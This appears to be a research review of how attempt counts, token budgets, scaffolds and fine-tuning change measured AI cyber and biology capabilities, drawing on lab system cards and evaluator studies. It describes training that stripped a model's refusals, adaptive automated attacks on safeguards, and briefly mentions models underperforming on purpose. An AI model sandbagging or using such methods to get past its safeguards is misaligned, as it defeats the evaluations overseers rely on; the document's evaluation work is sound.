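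Feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. (The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option.) On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Differences on the other three benchmarks were in the same direction, but feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

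Feedback helped mainly by getting the model to keep trying. On HLE, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens. When told its answer was wrong, the model more often tried something else. Successful runs on HLE took slightly more submissions with feedback than without, because they included questions on which the model would otherwise have stopped at a wrong answer.

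The official limit of 999 submissions was far more than the models could use. Three or four submissions produced 90% of the total gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Reaching that share took 12 or 13 on HLE, and on TerminalBench it took 5 with feedback and 14 without. An evaluator who withholds feedback on TerminalBench may therefore need to allow more submissions to see most of the gain.

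McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where the answer can be checked outside the model, such as by running a program or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. HLE tests that kind of reasoning, and feedback helped most there. The 25-point gain on HLE is therefore poor evidence about scientific advice, but feedback on hacking tasks is often realistic.

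The condition without feedback was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model was not told which one and a real user would have to choose. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an attacker without feedback might still get part of the benefit of multiple submissions.

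### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with a budget of ten million tokens for a task can allow one run of ten million or ten separate runs of one million each. The long run lets the model explore more and correct its mistakes. Ten short runs protect against a bad start, since a model that pursues a wrong idea in one run starts over in the next. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at equal total tokens, using pass@1 for the long run and pass@10 for the short ones.

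| Benchmark | One long run (pass@1) | Ten short runs (pass@10) | Total tokens from which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

A model can answer an HLE question in a few thousand tokens, so a fresh run gives it a second guess for little compute. Programming and mathematics problems require many steps that build on one another, and a run with a tenth of the budget often ends before the model makes much progress. The 2.8-point difference on FrontierMath is also tiny, since with twelve problems it amounts to about a third of a problem per model.

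The HealthBench result is the least trustworthy. Its grades run on a continuous scale, and for this comparison the researchers counted any score above 0.38 as a success. They found that the grading model's errors were large, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, but were as often too low as too high, and argued that such errors cancel out. They do cancel in an average, but not when one high score in ten tries counts as success. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, an answer that deserved 0.25 would pass about 29% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. The errors clustered on particular questions, so they inflated the success rate by less than this, but they may still explain a good part of the 28-point gain. Grading was much more reliable on HLE, where the grading model accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

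The researchers also inferred the short-run results from the long runs, by checking whether the model had succeeded within the first tenth of the tokens, instead of carrying out separate short runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that this works only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. People pace themselves differently for a day's work and a week's, and a model told that it had one million tokens might also have hurried. METR thinks the size of this effect is unclear. If it is substantial, the table understates what ten short runs can do.

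Research on open-ended problems, where a solution can always be improved, gives more support to starting again. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr describes METR's experience with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Single attempts typically levelled off with time, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew, which surprised the researchers. Agents on those tasks can usually see their own scores, so picking the best attempt is easy. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents a budget of 100 million tokens on each of fourteen optimisation and research problems. After a while, the agents improved no faster than repeated independent samples would have.

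The better choice therefore depends on why a model fails. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also cover 25 runs of 2 million. If every task had a 5% chance of being solved in each short run, 25 runs would solve 72% of the tasks, far more than the single long run. If instead the model always solved one task in twenty and never solved the others within 2 million tokens, 25 short runs would still solve only 5%. An evaluator who has tried only one method cannot tell how much the other would have added.

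### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A new model can score higher than an old one because it solves tasks the old one couldn't, needs fewer tokens to solve a task, or succeeds more often on tasks that both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it solves a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

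For each benchmark, the researchers estimated how the three quantities changed with release date, adjusting for task difficulty. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve a task of average difficulty. On the tasks it could solve at all, its success rate was about 22 points higher, and it wrote about a quarter as many tokens to solve them. The token comparison covers different sets of tasks, because newer models can solve harder ones. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest wrote about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

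Elsewhere the gains in efficiency were smaller or absent. On FrontierMath and HLE, newer models solved more problems, and did so more reliably, but did not clearly use fewer tokens. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in the analysis, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench. The analysis excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. Although newer models did better on average, UK AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

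Some of the measured growth in reach may be growth in reliability. A model that solves a task one time in ten has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, so the analysis will usually count that task as beyond the model's reach. If a more consistent successor then meets the threshold, the analysis will count the task as a new ability.

### Newer models gain less from trying again

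On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from replacing one long run with ten short ones. The researchers measured this trend with Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 if every newer model gains less than every older one and 0 if there is no trend. It was −0.73 on TerminalBench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both HLE and HealthBench, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. The three newest models all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench.

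These correlations all come from the same set of only six models. If release date made no difference, a correlation as strong as the one on TerminalBench, positive or negative, would turn up about 6% of the time. For SWE-Bench Pro the figure is 47%. All five correlations point the same way, which is reassuring, but they are not independent confirmations because they share the same models.

The pattern for resubmission is weaker and less consistent. Newer models gained less from it on HLE and TerminalBench. On HLE the correlation was −0.47 without feedback but only −0.07 with it, so newer models also benefited from being told that they were wrong. There was almost no trend on SWE-Bench Pro, the direction of the trend on FrontierMath depended on whether models received feedback, and newer models gained slightly more on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues think that newer models solve more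 tasks with their first submission, leaving less for later ones to add. Consistent with this, among runs that eventually succeeded on HLE and FrontierMath, newer models needed fewer submissions to reach a correct answer. There was no clear change on the other three benchmarks.

Part of the decline is arithmetic. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most ten points from further tries, so the smaller gains from retries largely reflect higher first-run success. The trend also doesn't hold for every recent model. In the office tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues ran, Kimi-K3 gained far more from extra attempts than GPT-6 Astra did, although the two had almost the same pass@1. McFadyen and colleagues tested only Anthropic and OpenAI models in their main experiment, so the trend may be specific to how those two companies train their models.

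For those models, at least, the main source of error in an evaluation has shifted from running each task only once to limiting the tokens in each run. A single run misses less of a model's capability than it used to, provided that the run is long enough. But newer models gain more from a large token budget, so a tight limit now hides more of what they can do. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between release date and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94.

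### Time horizons and the budget

Governments and companies often track AI progress with time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how evaluators fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time for each task, then find the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50% or 80%. UK AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

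The token limit affects this number because longer tasks take more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, UK AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and these minimums rose with the time a human needs for the task. A task that takes a human an hour typically takes an agent millions of tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off runs on long tasks but not short ones, and the long tasks are the ones needed to measure whether a model still succeeds as tasks get longer.

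Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Lyptus Research, a separate group, found a similar effect on the 50% horizon. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

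The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a low limit reduces their results the most and flattens the trend. For models released in the year before July 2026, UK AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. UK AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at the low limit. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months.

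The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) states that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and that few of those six have been timed with real people. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. The 14-hour estimate therefore extrapolates beyond the longest task in the set as of May. METR likewise considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

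Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that when a model reaches a longer horizon on a higher budget, much of the extra spending reflects longer tasks rather than brute force, since a person also charges more for a longer job. On this view, the model's cost should be measured as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. In UK AISI's figures, the larger budget reflects both longer tasks and more spending relative to their length. The budget rose 20-fold and the horizon about sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work nearly tripled. But a run that costs $10, or even $60, is still far cheaper than 14 hours of an expert's time, and cost would not deter an attacker at either limit.

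UK AISI knows that a limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but it has kept the limit for some comparisons because a constant limit allows comparison with older results, and because without it the best models succeed so often that the May analysis could not produce a horizon. In July 2026, UK AISI still used five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each to measure how far freely downloadable models lag behind the leading closed ones. Such a test can rank models under equal conditions, but it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous when used by someone willing to pay for 50 million tokens.

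## Experiments that vary the tools, prompts and training around a model

A larger token budget helps only if the model can use the extra tokens well, which depends largely on its scaffold. Suppose a model has to find an input that crashes a program. Without a scaffold, it can only read the code and write an answer. If the answer is one byte too short, the attempt fails, and the model starts the next one with no information about the mistake.

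With a scaffold, the model can test its input by running the program. The scaffold adds the program's output to the text that the model reads next, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. If the input is one byte too short, the output shows that the program is still running, and the model tries a longer input. The mistake is now one failed action within an attempt that may still succeed.

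A better scaffold can therefore raise pass@1 without any change to the model. If each guess has an independent 10% chance of being right and the scaffold lets the model test ten guesses per run, pass@1 rises from 10% to 65%, which is what pass@10 would have been without the scaffold. The gain will be larger if the model learns from its errors and smaller if it keeps repeating the same wrong guess.

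Scores also depend on what the scaffold keeps between calls. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisation ARC Prize as scoring the model at 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and at 99% with a different adapter between the model and the test. According to R&D World, the second adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next.

### Project Naptime

On CyberSecEval 2, the benchmark where better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores so much, models originally received a program's source code and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When Meta's researchers released the benchmark in April 2024, they concluded from the low scores that models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states".

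Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published results for the same tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a debugger, a Python interpreter, and a way to check whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps. These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests, where k is the number of attempts:

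| Model | Original prompt, k = 1 | Original prompt, k = 20 | Naptime, k = 1 | Naptime, k = 10 | Naptime, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. One attempt with tools did far better than twenty without them. The real difference is larger than the difference in scores, because the test gives half marks for a partial solution and every success with the original prompt was partial. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

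GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools because it was not good enough to use them. Scores also depended on Naptime's prompt, which did not originally tell the model to look for a vulnerability. When the researchers added that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The results were less dramatic in a second set of tests, on more complex memory flaws. Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. Adding the tools raised the score for a single attempt only to 0.36, but over 20 attempts the model scored 0.76 with tools and 0.42 without. Some of the programs had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, the scores over 20 attempts were 0.55 with tools and 0.32 without.

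Glazunov and Brand hoped that a model would work through several ideas within one attempt, but found this "highly inefficient" and recommended several independent attempts instead. They also thought that models had to improve substantially before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Meta's low scores were a very poor measure of what the models could do, but Meta's practical conclusion was fairly close to Project Zero's view at the time.

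That view soon needed revising because Project Zero's next system, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a real database program. Willison describes the discovery in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

Recent models achieve much more with ordinary tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert-supervised tests behind the finding that Astra was a Critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI used the standard scaffold of its coding agent, Codex, and gave the model source code, web access and common tools such as debuggers, much like Naptime's. The model could also run up to 64 helper agents. The experts were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra exploited a hardened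 operating system in less than 12 hours.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Astra's results might suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered that prediction and tested it by running five recent models in three scaffolds. The models had three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general office and research tasks. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

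The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, more than it changed the scores of the two smaller Claude models. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Sensitivity to the scaffold seemed to depend more on the model's developer than on its capability. The two more elaborate scaffolds used fewer tool calls on the harder questions but recovered more often from errors partway through a run.

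The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning in every run, so the planning scaffolds may have done work that the models would normally do themselves.

Training can also make a model's performance depend on a particular scaffold. In *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, every fine-tuned agent did worse in at least one scaffold it had not been trained in. Evaluators who test such a model only in their own scaffold may underestimate what it can do in the one it was trained for. All of these experiments used harmless tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured how scaffolds and question formats affect safety tests, identifies testing biological, chemical and cyber capabilities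 as the most urgent extension of its method.

### An attacker with a fixed budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. They assumed an attacker who spends less than $36 on eight hours of computing with an H100, a high-end AI chip. The attacker gets no help from experts or stronger models, and learns only whether each attempt worked.

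The Princeton-led team used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in an existing hacking scaffold, with a limit of 20 rounds of interaction per attempt. The main test consisted of 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. The researchers compared five kinds of improvement:

| Improvement | What the attacker does | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the agent again from a clean start | 33 runs |
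| More rounds | Raises the limit on steps within a run | 5 runs at 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its last failed run and rewrite its instructions | 15 runs |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successes at practice tasks | Up to 3 runs afterwards |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its scaffold, using practice tasks to compare versions | Up to 3 runs afterwards |

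Some of these methods need a target that the attacker can reset, such as a private copy of a program. Wei and colleagues call a target that remembers past attempts "stateful" and assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at it. The attacker can still train the model or improve the scaffold elsewhere before that attempt.

The best method raised the success rate from a pass@1 of 58% to a little over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt refinement is the most dangerous of the five methods, and that pass@k from plain repeated sampling therefore understates the threat. But in their results, prompt refinement left an average of 6.7 of the 36 tasks unsolved after ten tries, and repeated sampling left 7.0, so most of the gain came from trying again.

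Workflow refinement gave the clearest improvement for targets that allow only one attempt. It reduced the average number of failed tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, which raised pass@1 from 55% to 63% with the same model. The 55% differs from the 58% baseline because the two figures come from separate estimates. The original agent had failed about three tasks per run because the scaffold could not read its output. After refinement, this no longer happened.

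The evidence that self-training helps is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 33 successful runs improved results on the test tasks, but by their own counts, failed tasks rose from 16.2 to 16.8. Longer training made the model's attempts less varied. It raised pass@1 on the practice tasks but lowered pass@k for larger k, so an attacker who can retry may do better with a model trained for less time.

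These gains may not carry over to harder targets. On Cybench's 40 tasks, raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds reduced average failures only from 38.0 to 37.5. The agent often repeated the same useless command until it ran out of rounds. Still, the study gives evaluators good reason, in any test, to keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has.

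### Training a model to do its worst

OpenAI tried a much more expensive kind of elicitation before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good answers, to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

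Part of this training stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should test models both with and without such refusals, because attackers can often get around them. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After this training it scored about 72%, compared with roughly 20% for human experts. The released model would probably have refused a hundred times in a row, so a larger attempt budget would not have revealed this ability.

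Training did much less for laboratory troubleshooting. For a new test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used and that were not available online, introduced realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Training raised gpt-oss's pass@1 from about 23% to about 26%, or one or two more correct answers out of 52. On a similar test with published procedures, its score rose from 26.5% to 28.2%. OpenAI's o3, the best model on TroubleshootingBench at the time, scored about 32%.

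Allowing a second answer might have raised the model's score above the threshold. Pass@2 would be about 45%, well above the threshold, if the model had a 26% chance on every question, but it would still be about 26% if the model always answered the same quarter of the questions correctly and never the others. Comparing a model's best of two answers with an expert's score would be unfair as a test of skill, but a person in a laboratory can sometimes try a second suggestion after the first one fails, though each wrong suggestion may mean running another experiment.

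Wallace and colleagues gave the model more compute on a multiple-choice biology test by sampling several answers and taking the most common one, and found no improvement. That result is weak evidence about repeated attempts with feedback, because a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears once in ten tries, while someone who can test all ten will find it.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released a year after gpt-oss, scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores are above the 36.4% threshold, but they do not show that anyone could have got such a score out of gpt-oss.

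In hacking, training on 264 capture-the-flag exercises had no clear effect. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints in 30 runs of each evaluation. Thirty failures on one network are consistent with a true success rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 12 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

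The reasons for the failures are also less reassuring than the scores. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it lacked general competence as an agent, not knowledge of hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. A better scaffold might prevent some of these mistakes, and later models could make fewer of them without any special training in hacking.

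Wallace and colleagues also fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to reach a 75% success rate on the professional exercises. They think this many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group searching publicly available code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI asked outside experts to check whether it had tried hard enough. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines allowed only those that the company could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all reviewers and adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. The changes included tests of stronger scaffolds and more training data on laboratory troubleshooting.

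### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failures set no upper bound on its capabilities. Their argument applies even when a skilled team has tried better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have missed a method that works. Wallace and colleagues list several limitations of their own work, including simple scaffolds, small training sets and no training examples of unknown flaws in real software.

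One reply is that a model's true limits don't matter for misuse, because a capability that nobody can bring out cannot help a criminal. On this view, evaluators only need to be better at bringing out capabilities than the people they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. OpenAI's team had millions of dollars' worth of computing power and some of the best training methods in the world, and it still could not get gpt-oss past the expert threshold. This is fairly good evidence about what a small criminal group could have done with the model in 2025.

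Failed elicitation is weaker evidence about a government with comparable resources, and it becomes weaker with time. When someone discovers a better technique, a company can retest, restrict or withdraw a model it hosts. It can't recall an open-weight model, and attackers can apply every later scaffold and training method to their copies. Claims based on failed elicitation should therefore specify the attacker and the date. OpenAI's experiments support the claim that "a well-funded team could not do this in August 2025", but not that "the model cannot do this".

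The reply also applies only to misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out. A model may also underperform on purpose, and more attempts might not reveal this.

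## What developers and evaluators report, and what rules ask of them

Outsiders can judge what a model's failure on a test means only if they know how many attempts the model had, how long each could last and what software it ran with. Developers who publish these details usually do so in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers disclosed. OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking exercises but often pass@1 for AI self-improvement. For multiple-choice biology questions, it scored the most common of 32 answers. Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking exercises and pass@5 for a long virology test. The institute found no mention of repeated attempts or tools in the reports from Google DeepMind and Meta, and no tests from DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI.

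A researcher, like a hacker, can often run an AI agent several times and keep the best result, so pass@1 probably understated how much the models could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

### One benchmark, two scoring rules

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing more, but their rules still varied from test to test. The table shows what OpenAI states about some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra and what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states about Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

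| Developer | Domain | Test | Attempts and scoring | Limit on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking | ExploitBench | Best results from five attempts | Not given |
| OpenAI | Hacking | SRE-Bench | pass@1 and pass@4 | Not given |
| OpenAI | Hacking | ExploitGym | One success rate, attempts not given | Token cap, no time limit |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement | MLE-Bench Revised | Up to three submissions, with scores shown to the model | Not given |
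| OpenAI | Biology | TroubleshootingBench | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic | Hacking | ExploitBench | Mean of five attempts, and best results from three | 300 turns |
| Anthropic | Hacking | Firefox 147 | Mean of five attempts | Not given |
| Anthropic | Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | Mean of all attempts, number not given | Not given |

OpenAI and Anthropic both used ExploitBench, the benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. The model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks and earns up to 16 points for its progress on each. OpenAI credits the model with every point it earned in any of five attempts, and with all 16 if a single attempt gains full control. Anthropic publishes a percentage under almost the same name, but calculates it from three randomly chosen attempts. Ranking the two companies' models by this percentage would give OpenAI's models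 the advantage of two extra attempts.

Anthropic's other figures are more informative about single attempts. Mythos 5.1 earned an average of 11.80 points per attempt, which rose to 12.61 when the software told the model to keep trying each time it stopped early. Across both conditions, 222 of 410 runs (54%) produced a complete attack. Each flaw had ten runs, so those successes could have come from as few as 23 of the 41 flaws or from all of them. Based on the published total, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten runs, averaged over the flaws, could be anywhere from 56% to 100%.

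The two companies' scaffolds may also have differed. Anthropic used the standard scaffold from the benchmark's creators and warns that its results may not be comparable with scores on the public leaderboard. For an earlier article on the same benchmark, Anthropic ran each version of the test three times and reported both the highest level a model reached and its average.

On Firefox 147, the choice of measure hardly matters for the newest model, Mythos 5.1. The test gives a model 50 groups of known crashes in the Firefox browser and five attempts to turn each group into a working attack. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. With only five failures, it must have succeeded every time on at least 45 groups and at least once on 49 or more. Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, succeeded in 131 attempts. It could have succeeded at least once on anywhere from 27 to all 50 groups, and a reader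 would need the results for each group to know how many.

Anthropic has changed how it reports results on hacking exercises for a similar reason. In 2025 it reported pass@30. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a pass@1 of 100% on 35 of Cybench's 40 exercises, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's card, so more attempts could not have raised the score.

### Reading the GPT-6 Astra card

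SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. It has 262 tasks, and a model must meet all six of a task's objectives to solve it. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 55.9% and 68.7%. The system card gives the same four-attempt figures, which equal 260 tasks for Astra and 180 for Sol.

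Three extra attempts raised Astra's score by 11.2 points and Sol's by 12.8. Astra had only 12 points left to gain, so retrying recovered 93% of what it had missed, compared with 29% for Sol. If all the tasks had been equally difficult for Sol, four attempts would have solved about 96% of them. Most of Astra's failures were therefore due to chance and could be fixed by another run, while most of Sol's came from tasks it could solve rarely or never under OpenAI's settings.

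These percentages are less precise than they would be with 262 independent tasks, because OpenAI made all the tasks from 19 original programs. A model that understands one version of a program will probably do well on the others.

OpenAI sets no threshold score for SRE-Bench. If it had chosen 90%, Astra would have been below the threshold with one attempt and above it with four. The same would have been true of Sol with a threshold of 60%.

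A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The definition includes no score, success rate or number of attempts. Read literally, it requires only one verified success per system, so pass@k with a large k fits it better than pass@1. It also leaves open how many systems count as "many". The card describes successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and OpenAI had to judge how far those results would extend to other systems.

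Limits on individual runs mattered more on the benchmark that OpenAI built from recently published flaws. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and Sol 5.5%, which makes Astra look about seven times as capable. According to a footnote to the launch announcement, Sol scored so low because of a 300-turn limit per run, which paying customers would not face. With fewer such restrictions, Sol scored 11.5%, and Astra's lead shrank to a factor of about 3.4. Anthropic's ExploitBench runs also had a 300-turn limit, so the results may understate what its model could do in a longer run.

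The announcement's scores are also each model's highest at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but it gives a higher score than a user would get from a setting chosen in advance.

Companies can report results on the same benchmark in ways that can't be compared. noze points out that OpenAI gives its ExploitGym result as a percentage, while the Chinese developer Z.ai reports the number of tasks solved within time limits that it adjusts for each model's speed.

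In biology evaluations, how refusals are scored can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's threshold on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge is 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had declined to answer some questions fully. When OpenAI counted those questions as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound.

### What Irregular's assessment adds

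OpenAI also asked Irregular, the outside testing company, to assess Astra. Irregular reported averages for some results and "solved at least once" for others, and OpenAI's card fills in some of the missing figures. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, the results were:

| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 |

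Suppose a regulator required stronger safeguards for any model that succeeded on half of these scenarios. Sol would be well below that threshold if the regulator used average success, but above it if the regulator counted scenarios solved at least once. Astra would likewise fall below a 75% threshold on the first measure and above it on the second. Yet Astra leads Sol by about 30 percentage points on either measure, and by about the same on SRE-Bench with one attempt or four. In these tests, the choice of measure had little effect on the comparison between the models, but it could easily change whether either model crossed a threshold.

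A count of solved tasks can hide a weakness. Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 shorter challenges at least once. It succeeded on every attempt in two of the three categories, simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, so both unsolved challenges must have been in the third, evasion (avoiding detection). Its average success rate in evasion was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. For an attacker who must avoid being noticed, that rate would matter much more than the number of challenges solved.

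Irregular's largest test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges against real software and devices. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group, called Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If the seven challenges were a random sample of such targets, Astra's true success rate on them could still be as high as about a third, at 95% confidence. Irregular's difficulty labels were only rough predictions, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and 30% of the "Medium" ones.

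OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into hardened targets, in long runs with web access and helper agents. Irregular's environments had no access to the public internet, and Irregular does not say in its article how many runs or tokens it allowed for each challenge. The difference in results may come from the targets, the tools or the budget, but the published information isn't enough to tell which. Someone who saw only Irregular's results might well have concluded that Astra fell short of the Critical level.

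### Safeguard tests, where one failure is enough

Safeguard tests reverse the scoring. The tester plays an attacker seeking dangerous help from the model, and the developer wants every attempt to fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts its approach to the model's answers. The attacker has a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

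For the defender, passing means resisting all k attempts, and the chance of doing so is pass^k. If the attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them will withstand ten in a row about 90% of the time, but 100 only about 37% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than these figures imply.

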